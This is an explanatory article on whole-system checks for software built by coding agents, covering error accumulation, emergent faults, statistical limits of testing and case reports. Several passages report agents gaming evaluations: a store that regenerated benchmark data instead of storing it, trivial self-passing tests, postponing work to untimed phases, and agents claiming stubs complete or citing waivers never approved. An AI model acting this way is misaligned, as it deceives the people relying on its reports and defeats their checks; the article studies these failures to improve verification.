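# Whole-system checks on software and other work built by AI

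## Why checked parts can make a faulty whole

A whole-system check examines a finished piece of work as assembled, or its overall structure, rather than one of its pieces. These checks have become more important because of coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human intervention. In *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, Alenezi (2026) reviewed 23 studies and concluded that code has become abundant and that verification now limits the pace of development. Alenezi also found that language models perform much worse on interdependent or architecturally complex work, a finding that applies directly to large programs.

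An artifact is the finished thing an AI has built, such as a program, a codebase or a research paper. A step check, such as a unit test of one function or a review of one code change, covers one piece of the work. Security, data consistency and ease of change are system-level properties because they depend on how the parts act together. Every check needs an oracle, which is the specification, reference program, rule or person used to judge whether an observed behavior is right.

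Six techniques can check the whole system. An end-to-end test runs the complete system on a realistic task and checks the result. In a property-based test, someone writes a rule meant to hold for all inputs, and a program generates inputs to find one that breaks it. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of random or mutated inputs while a monitor watches for crashes, hangs or other obvious faults. In an architecture review, people examine how a system divides into parts and how those parts depend on one another, then judge whether the design suits what the system must do and how it will change. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the whole system as an adversary would. In a staged release, operators give a new version to a growing share of users, watch for harm, and keep a way to withdraw the version.

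An artifact can pass every step check and still fail as a whole. Small errors can slip past the checks and accumulate, or the parts can interact in a faulty way even though each one meets its own specification.

### Errors that accumulate

If a job takes *n* steps, each right with probability *p* and independent of the others, then all of them are right with probability *p*ⁿ. For 200 steps at 0.999, that is about 0.82, so nearly one artifact in five contains at least one wrong step. Even 0.999 is a generous assumption, because an agent that errs once in a hundred steps reaches it only if a check on each step catches nine errors in ten and each caught error is repaired correctly. Without that check, the chance of 200 right steps falls to about 13%. Getting all 200 right 95% of the time requires an error rate of roughly one in 3,900 steps. Not every wrong step matters to a user, but nobody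 knows beforehand which ones will.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this with actual agents. They cut the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Ten models worked through the chains, starting a fresh conversation for each request and building on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests ran after every request, and the agents never learned the results. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests, passed every hidden test at the end of 51% of chains, and got through only 39% of chains without failing a request or breaking an earlier test along the way.

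Multiplying the success rates of individual requests predicts the share of flawless chains fairly well. A failure rate of 3 to 6% per request, compounded over twenty requests, gives between 54% and 29% flawless chains, and the measured rates for the ten models ran from 56% down to 28%. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent, and real errors cluster. Requests that started from a broken state failed about twice as often, and the agents ever repaired only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed. Some of the higher failure rate reflects harder requests that happen to fall close together. Yet when Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' own correct code, the failure rate was still 9 to 19 points lower. Assuming independence therefore gives a fair estimate of how many artifacts contain a flaw but underestimates how bad the flawed ones are.

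The agents checked each step with tests they wrote themselves, and they reported a request complete once those tests passed. The tests barely lowered the chance of a miss. A check can't catch a mistake that the builder and the checker share, which engineers call a common-mode error. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark that has agents set up, write and test a fix in one run, reports a cruder version of this problem, in which agents often wrote trivial tests that their own code passed, so the task ended sooner. A second model as reviewer helped little in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, where models that judged a finished implementation were right 53% of the time. An outside message that verification had failed, with no details, followed by one round of repair, helped more and raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. However, the repairs also increased the share of chains in which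 an agent broke a working test.

Better step checks would in principle prevent accumulation, but the same experiments suggest a limit. For nine of the ten models, requests failed most often because the agent had broken behavior unrelated to the request. A check of only the part being changed would not have caught this.

### Faults between correct parts

Safety engineers knew about this problem well before coding agents existed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from accidents in which every component meets its requirements but the combination is dangerous. Her example of the second kind is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated these signals as evidence of touchdown, which is how its engineers had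 learned to interpret them. It shut down the descent engines while the lander was still above the surface, causing it to crash.

Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it exists only at the level of the whole system. Engineers can test a valve to establish its reliability, but they can't determine whether it is safe without knowing the plant around it. Examining each part of a system separately assumes that a part behaves the same alone as in its place, and that the parts combine in simple ways. Leveson grants that these assumptions hold for much of physics, but they fail for complex software, which is too organized for statistical averages and too intricate for complete analysis. She proposes looking for constraints on how the parts may act together and making sure that something in the design enforces them.

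A small payment system has the same structure. Suppose an agent writes two functions. The payment function takes a customer and an amount, sends a charge to a payment provider and returns the receipt. The retry function runs any operation it receives and, if the operation times out, runs it again, up to three times. The agent tests the payment function against a simulated provider and confirms that one call produces one charge and that a declined card produces an error. It then tests the retry function on a dummy operation that times out twice before succeeding, and the function returns the result of the third attempt. All the tests pass, and both functions meet their specifications.

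Now a customer buys something for $40, and the shop's code runs the payment function inside the retry function. The provider takes the $40, but the connection drops before the receipt arrives. The payment function times out, so the retry function runs it again. The provider receives what looks like a new, valid request, takes another $40, and this time the receipt arrives. The shop's records show one successful sale, but the customer has paid $80.

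The fault depends on what a timeout means. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for the payments company Stripe, distinguishes three ways a call between two computers can fail: the connection never opens, the call is cut off midway, or the call succeeds but the reply is lost. Retrying is plainly safe only when the connection never opened. In the dummy operation the agent used to test the retry function, a timeout always meant that nothing had happened.

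The usual fix is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to an operation so that the provider can recognize a repeat and return the saved result instead of charging again. This fix can still fail because of how the parts interact. If the payment function creates a new key each time it runs, every call from the retry function will use a different key, and Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a guide for programmers, warns that a new key can start a second operation. The shop has to create the key once per order and use it for every attempt. According to the guide, Stripe may also discard keys after 24 hours, so a retry that waits in a queue for longer than that could charge the customer twice even with the correct key. A unit test that only checks whether a key is present would pass in all these cases.

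| Check | Would it expose the double charge? |
|---|---|
| Tests of either function alone | No, however many cases they include |
| Review of one code change | Only if the reviewer also opens the other function |
| End-to-end test | Not on a healthy network; yes if the test drops the provider's reply after the charge and then counts the charges |
| Property-based test | Yes, if someone writes the rule "at most one charge per order" and the generator can produce lost replies |
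| Fuzzing | Not by watching for crashes or hangs, since there are none; yes if someone adds the same rule as an oracle and the inputs include lost replies |
| Architecture review | Yes, if a reviewer asks which part guarantees a single charge and finds that none does |
| Red-teaming | Possibly; an attacker has more to gain from the same fault in refunds, where the shop pays out twice |
| Staged release | Yes, after some real customers have paid twice, provided that operators compare charges with orders |

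The proviso about staged release matters because retries reduce the number of purchases that end in a visible error, so an operator who watched only the error rate would see an improvement.

A good specification for the payment function would have required idempotency from the start, but only someone who had already thought about retries, and therefore about the whole system, would notice that the requirement was missing. Better specifications help. *The Specification Gap* (2026) compares code from a single agent with code that separate agents wrote in pieces, over 51 tasks and four levels of detail in the specification. The share of tests passed fell by about 33 percentage points for both arrangements between the fullest specification and the barest. But even with the fullest specification, the single agent's code passed 88.6% of tests, compared with 58.2% for the code written in pieces,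 because the separate agents had to guess at compatible data structures.

Larger studies of agents find similar problems. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks that involved building up features in existing software over several rounds of requests, and examined every failed run. In 75.3% of these runs, the agent had skipped a relevant check of the path a user would take, or had tested a helper, stub or stand-in instead. In one example, an internal merge routine passed its test while the live service went on using the old behavior. The figure covers only failed runs, so we can't tell from it how often successful agents skipped the same check. Perhaps more telling, inconsistent shared state between components caused 32.4% of final failures on tasks that no model solved, compared with 2.6% on tasks that some models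 solved.

*LoLBench* (2026), which evaluates 28 agents on large software systems, attributes the largest share of failures to trouble finding the right places to change. In nearly all of these cases, the solution reached some of the relevant modules but missed others. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), teams of agents built systems from scratch, and 86% of the failed items still earned partial credit. The systems ran, and the typical failure was a function that was present but left out a secondary effect. For example, deleting an account cancelled the user's login token but left the user's messages in place.

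Step checks are still needed. *Position* (2026) argues, in discussing coding benchmarks, that a test of the combined parts is closer to real use but does not identify the component that broke, and an end-to-end run of an agent on one task can take hours. In the payment example, an end-to-end test would show two charges for one order, and a programmer would then find two functions that each meet their specification.

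### Three gaps between a passed check and acceptable behavior

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give a way to sort such failures by what has to change. They describe development as a loop in which a builder revises an implementation *P* until an evaluator *E* accepts it against written requirements *R*, under a model *M* of the conditions of use:

*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass

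("Model" here means a set of assumptions about the environment, not a language model.) This loop leaves out what people actually want, which Krentsel and colleagues call intent, and the real world in which the program will run.

The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what the written requirements contain. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and real conditions. The evaluation gap occurs inside the loop, when the evaluator accepts a program that violates the written requirements under the assumed conditions, usually because no test covered the case. Krentsel and colleagues illustrate the two outer gaps with an agent assigned to speed up a data store. The agent achieved about six times the throughput by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them, and the result passed every correctness test.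 The requirements omitted the rule that a store must keep whatever its clients put in it (requirement gap), and the test data were predictable, unlike real data (model gap).

The double charge could fall under any of the three. If the shop had written down "one charge per order" and had listed lost replies among the expected conditions, its tests had an evaluation gap, and the remedy is to fix the code and add the missing test. If nobody had written the rule, somebody must first add it to the requirements. If the simulated provider always replied, the assumed conditions need correcting. The scheme is a good way to find the document or test that needs repair, so that the next agent does not repeat the mistake. It is a poor way to count kinds of bugs, because the label depends on what people happened to write down.

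A sound formal proof can close the evaluation gap, but it leaves the two outer gaps unchanged. Krentsel and colleagues accept that all three can close in a bounded case, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where one formula gives the right answer for each of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. Even there, the result covers only addition, not heat, timing or power use. They argue that for software in an open and changing world, people can narrow the outer gaps but cannot certify that they are closed. Extra reviewers do little to narrow them if they all work from the same requirements and assumptions.

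End-to-end tests, property-based tests and fuzzing mainly address the evaluation gap. They run the assembled program through cases that step checks never reached and check it against requirements that somebody has already settled. In fuzzing, the only requirement may be that the program must not crash or hang. An end-to-end test with deliberate network faults or recorded traffic also narrows the model gap, and Krentsel and colleagues propose using fuzzing to find cases where two readings of a requirement disagree, so that a person can choose between them.

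Architecture review fits the scheme less neatly, but it mainly addresses the requirement gap, since written requirements seldom cover how easily the next team can change the system. Red-teaming mainly addresses the model gap, because attackers supply hostile conditions that ordinary tests leave out, though an attack may also reveal behavior that the requirements permit and nobody wants. Staged release addresses the model gap most directly, by gradually exposing the program to real conditions. Operators can then use what they learn to correct the requirements and the tests.

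For every technique, we can therefore ask what it finds that step checks miss and what a person must still decide. An end-to-end test with a dropped reply finds the double charge, but only if someone has decided that each order should be charged once. Other decisions remain after the repair. Stripe advises programmers to reconcile the records before repeating a charge whose outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, but the merchant must decide whether to ship the goods in the meantime.

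## Theory: what a passed test of the whole can prove

Suppose the shop in the payment example has written down its rule of one charge per order and repaired its code. An end-to-end test then runs 10,000 purchases, and none produces a double charge. With a short calculation, the shop can use this result to put an upper limit on how often the program charges a customer twice, but the result can't show that this never happens.

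### The ceiling after a clean record

Let *p* be the probability that one run fails. Assume that the *n* test runs are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. The probability that all *n* runs succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program with a high *p* would rarely produce such a record, so we can ask how large *p* must be before a clean record becomes a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

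Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Any program that fails more often than this would have failed at least one of the tests at least 95% of the time. This is what testers mean by "95% confidence" that *p* lies below 3/*n*. It differs from a 95% chance that this particular program is good enough, which would also depend on how likely a bad program was before the test.

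For 10,000 clean runs, the ceiling is 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,300 runs. A shop that takes a million orders a day could still double-charge 300 customers a day without contradicting the test. To lower the ceiling to one in a million, the shop would need three million clean runs. If one run fails and the shop leaves the program as it is, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the same ceiling requires nearly 60% more runs.

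### Why testing cannot reach very high reliability

The same reasoning works for programs that run continuously. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), and setting this to 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3/λ. A claim of at most one failure per billion hours therefore needs roughly 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

The billion-hour figure comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that it is less strict than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But the certification guidance of the time set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could support one.

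In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for shortcuts and found none that worked. One shortcut they considered was testing many copies at once. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies side by side would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

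Another shortcut is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, fit a curve and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, that program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last bugs are too rare to find in any practical amount of time. Finding just the final bug would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program, if the tests ran at the speed of real operation.

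Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows like this because programmers first find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

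They then ask how long a program with a clean record will go on working. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another *t* hours after *t*₀ clean hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 95% chance of surviving another 53. A strong prior belief that the program is reliable would allow a stronger claim, but the claim would rest almost entirely on that belief. For a thousand hours of testing to give even odds of a million failure-free hours, the observer must more or less believe before the test that the program will run that long.

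A good record on earlier projects is the obvious source of such belief, but it justifies less confidence than people tend to assume. If each project has the same unknown chance of success and the observer again starts with no opinion, then after *n* successes in *n* projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten good systems in a row from the same coding agent, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%. This also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

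These limits depend on how many inputs the system receives. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing, while a flight controller needs over a million years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that level of reliability takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is often feasible.

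With enough computing power, a million emulated copies could log 3 billion hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap simulation has weakened the old objection that testing takes too long, and say they never set a fixed numerical limit. They now question whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. If an oracle detects only half of all failures, the ceiling doubles to 6/*n*. If it can't detect some kind of failure at all, a clean record puts no ceiling on how often that kind occurs.

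Most of what coding agents build doesn't need to be as reliable as aviation software, and many programs can easily be run tens of thousands of times. For such software, the assumptions behind the calculation are a bigger worry than the number of runs.

### When the tests differ from real use

A program's failure rate depends on the environment it runs in. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to use a result from one environment to predict the failure rate in another. Test cases therefore have to be statistically representative of real inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that testers in industry have managed this, but not always easily.

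The cost of getting it wrong is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share *q* of real use consists of situations that never occur in the tests. The tests put a ceiling of 3/*n* on failures in the remaining share and no ceiling at all on failures in *q*, so the overall ceiling is

(1 − *q*) × 3/*n* + *q*

If one payment in a thousand loses its reply and the test network never loses any, 10,000 clean purchases put the ceiling on the failure rate at 0.13% instead of 0.03%. A million clean purchases would only lower it to just over 0.1%. More runs on the same network are therefore nearly useless, while a few hundred runs with dropped replies would help a lot. Testers can choose between the two only if they know that replies can get lost, and roughly how often.

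### When an agent revises its work until the tests pass

The calculation also assumes that the tests did not influence the program. Coding agents routinely break this assumption by running the tests, reading the failures and changing the code until everything passes.

Letting an agent submit many programs and keep any that passes weakens the evidence from a passed test, even if the agent learns nothing from its failures. A program that fails on 1% of real inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, which is why a clean record normally supports the claim that a program fails on at most 1% of inputs. But if the agent submits 50 such programs, each failing on different inputs, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%, so a clean record no longer supports that claim.

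Agents also learn from their failures, which makes the record even weaker as evidence. In the extreme case, a program that stores the answers to the 300 tests passes them all and may fail on every other input. Krentsel and colleagues describe the general problem as using one evaluator as both target and judge. An agent learns more about what the evaluator rewards from every error message, benchmark score and review comment, and over thousands of rapid attempts it can find omissions that a human programmer would never have looked for.

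Even a repair made in good faith means that earlier runs no longer count as evidence, because they tested a different program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the repaired version for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. If an agent revises its work forty times, only runs of the final version count toward the ceiling.

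Krentsel and colleagues recommend that the final evaluation use held-out tests, which the agent never sees during development. If testers draw *n* fresh cases from real use after the program is complete and run them once, the 3/*n* bound applies again.

A held-out test set can be reused to a limited extent. Suppose an agent may submit up to *k* versions, is told only "pass" or "fail" each time, and stops at the first pass. The chance that any of *k* programs with failure rate *p* passes all *n* tests is at most *k*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a ceiling on the failure rate of about ln(20*k*)/*n*, which is 3.0/*n* for one attempt, 3.7/*n* for two, 5.3/*n* for ten and 9.9/*n* for a thousand. The ceiling therefore rises slowly with the number of attempts. The single round of repair that Cuadron and Gupta allowed after an unexplained failure message would raise it only from 3.0/*n* to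 3.7/*n*. But the formula no longer applies once the feedback identifies the failed inputs. Those cases then become ordinary development tests, and the final check needs new ones.

### A store that passed without storing anything

Held-out tests do not help if they come from the same flawed source as the tests the agent saw. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the data store that regenerated its contents. The team built Jitskit, a pipeline of agents that writes a key-value store for one particular use. A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key and later asks for it back. One agent plans the design, another writes the code, and a third reads the results and suggests changes. The pipeline repeats this cycle to raise throughput. The team chose key-value stores partly because the oracle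 only has to check that a read returns exactly the bytes the client last wrote.

The sixfold jump in throughput came after about twelve rounds without progress. A surprised reviewer opened the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handles reads. The standard benchmark YCSB computes each value from its key and a small seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value when a client requested it. The paper's standard YCSB-style workload has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, so the program would store 4 GB of seeds instead of 25 GB of values, and everything could fit in memory.

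This store's failure rate on benchmark data was zero. It would have passed another billion tests, including held-out ones, as long as their values came from the same generator. With a customer's own data, nearly every read would have returned the wrong bytes. The later version of Jitskit checks reads against earlier writes, up to 1.07 billion times in its longest reported run. Naively applying 3/*n* to that run would give an upper limit of three failures in a billion. But Liu and colleagues state that passing the suite does not prove a store fit for deployment, because the store may still break a rule that nobody wrote down.

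To fix this case, they put hidden randomness, different in every run, into the values and added tests that restart the store or restrict its memory and then read the data back. They also added an auditor agent that periodically compares the code with the specification and writes new tests for any shortcut it finds. The plain coding agent they used for comparison had no auditor, and it found shortcuts of its own. On one workload, it postponed index updates until the validation phase, which the benchmark did not time.

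A second Jitskit case shows why a person still has to decide what counts as cheating. No test can settle the question, because the answer depends on who will use the store. The keys in a recorded workload from Meta happened to be whole numbers with few gaps, so the agent dropped the hash function that normally assigns keys to slots and used each number directly as a position. This made the store faster, but with text keys or scattered numbers the store would silently return wrong results. Liu and colleagues propose scrambling the keys in each test run, unless future users really will have whole-number keys with few gaps. In that case, someone should write this into the specification, and the same code becomes a legitimate optimization.

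### Checkers that make the same mistakes

The obvious response to an imperfect check is to add a second one. How much this helps depends on how often the two share a common-mode error. The probability that a fault escapes two checkers is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and err independently, 1% of faults escape both. If the second checker catches only half of what the first missed, 5% escape, five times as many. Adding more checkers of the same type won't reduce that figure if none of them can detect the remaining faults.

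Engineers have long hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams work from one specification, their versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's answer. If each version fails on a share *p* of inputs and the failures are independent, a vote among three fails with a probability of about 3*p*². Butler and Finelli show how much this result depends on independence. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, run once a second and fail independently, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing within an hour. Without independence, that probability could be anything from zero to about 1%.

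Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the experimenters ran them on a million inputs. The versions were reliable, failing on an average of 0.07% of inputs. But they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes them as limiting this conclusion to the particular problem in their experiment. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the conclusion.

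Programs written by people who never speak to each other can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini give this explanation in words, and a small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on 7% of the hard ones, and that no version fails on the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.07%, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on about one input in 2 million (0.0007²). Instead, they fail together on about one in 20,000 (0.01 × 0.07²), which is a hundred times as many. Littlewood and Strigini add that extra versions did improve reliability in experiments, but by much less than independence would imply.

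The question matters again because versions now take little work to produce. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that people have started to use language models to create many versions from one specification. We can't use Knight and Leveson's figures to predict how far these versions will fail together, because their programmers were human. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, the tests that agents wrote for their own code barely lowered the chance of a miss. The tests may have shared many of the code's mistakes, or they may simply have been poor.

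A team can measure how often its own checkers miss the same faults. It could plant 200 known faults in a system and give the system to two models for review. If each model misses 20 faults and their misses are independent, about 2 faults should escape both. If 10 escape both, the second model catches only half of what the first one missed. The result would hold for faults like the planted ones, but it can't rule out rare shared failures. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two versions fail together a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

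Using a different model as the reviewer is one way to reduce the overlap. Krentsel and colleagues put more weight on what the reviewer can see, and treat independence as depending on evidence and authority rather than on which agent does the reviewing. The key-value store supports their view. A second model that checked the same reads against the same generated values would have approved the store, even if it had been trained very differently. The reviewer who caught the trick had a suspicious throughput figure and the source code, and knew that a store is supposed to keep the data written to it.

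### What a proof of the whole adds

A formal proof covers every run that its assumptions allow, including cases that no tester thought of. For those runs, it lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to zero. It also avoids the problem of selection, because a proof accepted by a sound proof checker is equally valid whether the agent found it on the first attempt or the thousandth.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they did not yet do so for any. Krentsel and colleagues now cite guarantees for real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and the distributed systems of the IronFleet project, but even these proofs close only the evaluation gap.

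Suppose someone had tried to prove that every read from the key-value store returns the last value written, for any value a client might choose. The proof would have failed, because a 16-byte seed can't reproduce an arbitrary 100-byte value. A proof that assumed values come from the benchmark's generator would have succeeded, but the store would still have been useless to a customer. Krentsel and colleagues mention a less contrived case, in which a proof that data survive a crash assumes that the disk actually writes data when told to, which some disks fail to do.

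They also cite Fonseca and colleagues' (2017) empirical study of formally verified distributed systems when they warn that assumptions about the environment, and the boundary with code that the proof takes on trust, remain unverified. The proof can also contain an error. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a team that discovers such an error learns nothing about the program's true failure rate, which could be very high or very low. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

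More elaborate checking by machine has the same limit. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes a system that a language model built for managing software projects. The model worked under 64 specifications, about 1,300 generated tests and 28 automatic checks that can block a change. Chen and Cheng claim only that the system is free of the kinds of fault they listed. When a new kind of fault gets past the checks, people decide whether to add it to the list, and only people judge whether the specifications fit the world.

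Littlewood and Strigini suggest relying less on the large program by putting the dangerous function into a separate part that is as simple as possible. In the payment example, every charge could go through a small component that blocks a second charge for the same order. A team might be able to prove this component correct even if the rest of the shop's code is far too large for a proof. Someone would still have to show that no charge can reach the payment provider by another route.

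## Case reports: large programs built by agents and run end to end

Almost any team can run a large program on a job that a user would give it, though few can prove the program correct. An end-to-end test is a repeatable version of such a run. Three projects from 2026 show what these tests find in programs too large for anyone to read closely. In one, agents rebuilt a set of Linux utilities; in another, they wrote a C compiler; and in the third, they translated Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, into a different programming language.

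### How an end-to-end test is built

The task should make many parts of the program work together in combinations that users need. For example, `make` is a utility that builds software by running commands in the right order. A tester who writes a ten-line build file for it will include only the features that come to mind, while the build files of a real database server use features that its programmers needed over many years, including some that the tester has never heard of.

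The environment has to resemble real use and stay the same from one run to the next. Testers usually run the program in a container, an isolated space with its own files and fixed versions of other software. A container also limits the damage if the program deletes files or starts thousands of processes. If the test needs a fault, such as the lost reply in the payment example, the environment must produce it at the right moment.

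The weakest check is whether the job finished. A build can finish without an error and still produce a database that loses records, so a better check also runs the database's own tests. If an older program does the same job, testers can compare its output with the new program's, although someone has to decide which differences are acceptable. For example, a change in the wording of an error message may not matter, but a missing line of output does.

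When the test fails, testers still have to find the faulty part. If they have a known good version of each part, they can swap good versions into half of the program and run the test again. If the failure disappears, the fault was in the half they replaced. Each run halves the number of parts that could be faulty, so finding one faulty part among 1,024 takes ten runs. If they have no known good versions, testers can search the program's history in the same way for the change after which the test first failed.

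Halving works badly if the failure is intermittent. Suppose a faulty program fails in only 80% of runs. On average, half the steps test a version that contains the fault, and one in five of those tests passes anyway. Each step therefore has a 10% chance of giving the wrong result, so all ten steps are right only about 35% of the time. Running each test three times raises this to about 96%, but it's better to control the environment so that the failure occurs every time.

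### Ten Linux utilities rebuilt from their manuals

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had agents write new versions of ten standard Linux utilities in C. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and used the published documentation as the specification. The finished programs ranged from about 400 lines to nearly 20,000. The agents could not read or run the existing versions, although the source code of those versions may have been in the model's training data. Shafique and colleagues inspected both sets of programs and found no noticeable similarities.

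The work went through five stages:

1. An agent turns the documentation into a checklist, with one entry for each documented behavior, and writes tests for every entry. It adds the original project's tests if they are public.
2. Another agent plans the program's components, data structures and error handling. A critic agent compares the plan with the documentation, and a human operator settles questions that the documentation leaves open.
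3. Agents write the code one checklist entry at a time, run the tests and make repairs until the whole suite passes.
4. An agent that took no part in the coding reads and runs the finished program to see whether it does what the documentation requires. It can accept the program, return it for repair or refer an ambiguity to the operator.
5. A new agent looks for security defects. Every repair goes back through the fourth stage, and the cycle ends when no serious findings remain or after 20 security audits.

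The agents were not allowed to fuzz their own programs, because Shafique and colleagues were saving fuzzing for the final evaluation. (In that evaluation, the agents' versions had fewer crashes and hangs than the human-written ones.)

None of these stages detected the missing features in `less`, a utility that displays long text one screen at a time. Eleven of its command-line options did nothing. The program recognized each option and stored the user's choice, but no other code used it. The defect remained after four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. The plan had correctly listed incremental scrolling as necessary for several options, but no agent wrote the scrolling code.

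Some of the tests only checked that the program accepted an option. A useful test would compare the screen with the option on and off. Shafique and colleagues suggest a separate review of the test suite to sort tests by how thoroughly they exercise a feature. A team could also disable the code behind a feature and see whether any test fails. Fuzzing would not have helped, since an option that does nothing doesn't make the program crash or hang.

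The new version of `make` had a more serious problem. At first it could build little beyond a simple C program, even though it had passed all the tests that agents wrote for it and gone through more than 20 conformance audits. Shafique and colleagues discovered this by using it to build the Linux kernel in tiny, default and full configurations, along with 17 other packages, including the PostgreSQL database, the FFmpeg video tools and the OpenSSL encryption library. These builds exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to fix.

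The tests and the code both came from the same checklist, so anything missing from it would be missing from both, which is a common-mode error. The people who wrote the kernel's build files had never seen the checklist, so those files could require features that weren't on it.

More audits would have been a poor substitute. In `grep`, which searches text for a pattern, four audits, the agents' tests and the original project's tests all missed the absence of a documented option. Another audit reported a fault that did not exist. The manual says a negative limit on the number of matching lines means "no limit", but the auditor concluded that the program should reject negative numbers. An agent made the change, and the next auditor reread the manual and reversed it.

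The audits found faults that a successful build would never reveal. One auditor noticed that the file-transfer program `tnftp` could print a server's replies directly to the user's terminal, so a malicious server could hide control codes in them that the terminal would obey. Building the Linux kernel tests whether `make` works, but finding this fault required a person or agent to consider what an attacker could do.

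The human operator had a good deal to do. The manuals sometimes contradicted themselves, the original projects' tests sometimes required undocumented behavior, and the original programs did not always follow their own manuals. In such cases the operator could run the same input on the original program and decide which behavior to follow. The operator also had to check whether features were finished, because agents reported some as complete when they had written only a stub and skipped others by claiming a waiver that the operator had never approved.

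Shafique and colleagues later asked an agent to replace the pattern-matching library in the indexing program `ptx`. The agent finished in about 15 minutes, but the new library didn't support a syntax that two of the program's options needed, and the agent referred the conflict to the operator. A test can show that the two options no longer work as documented, but the operator still had to decide whether a safer library was worth losing them.

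### A C compiler that borrowed a working one

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one in two weeks. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access, and Carlini did not supervise them. He put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of their environment, because agents given a flawed test will solve the wrong problem.

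Each agent had its own container and chose its own next task. This worked well as long as the tests failed for unrelated reasons. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different small open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, 16 agents achieved little more than one would have.

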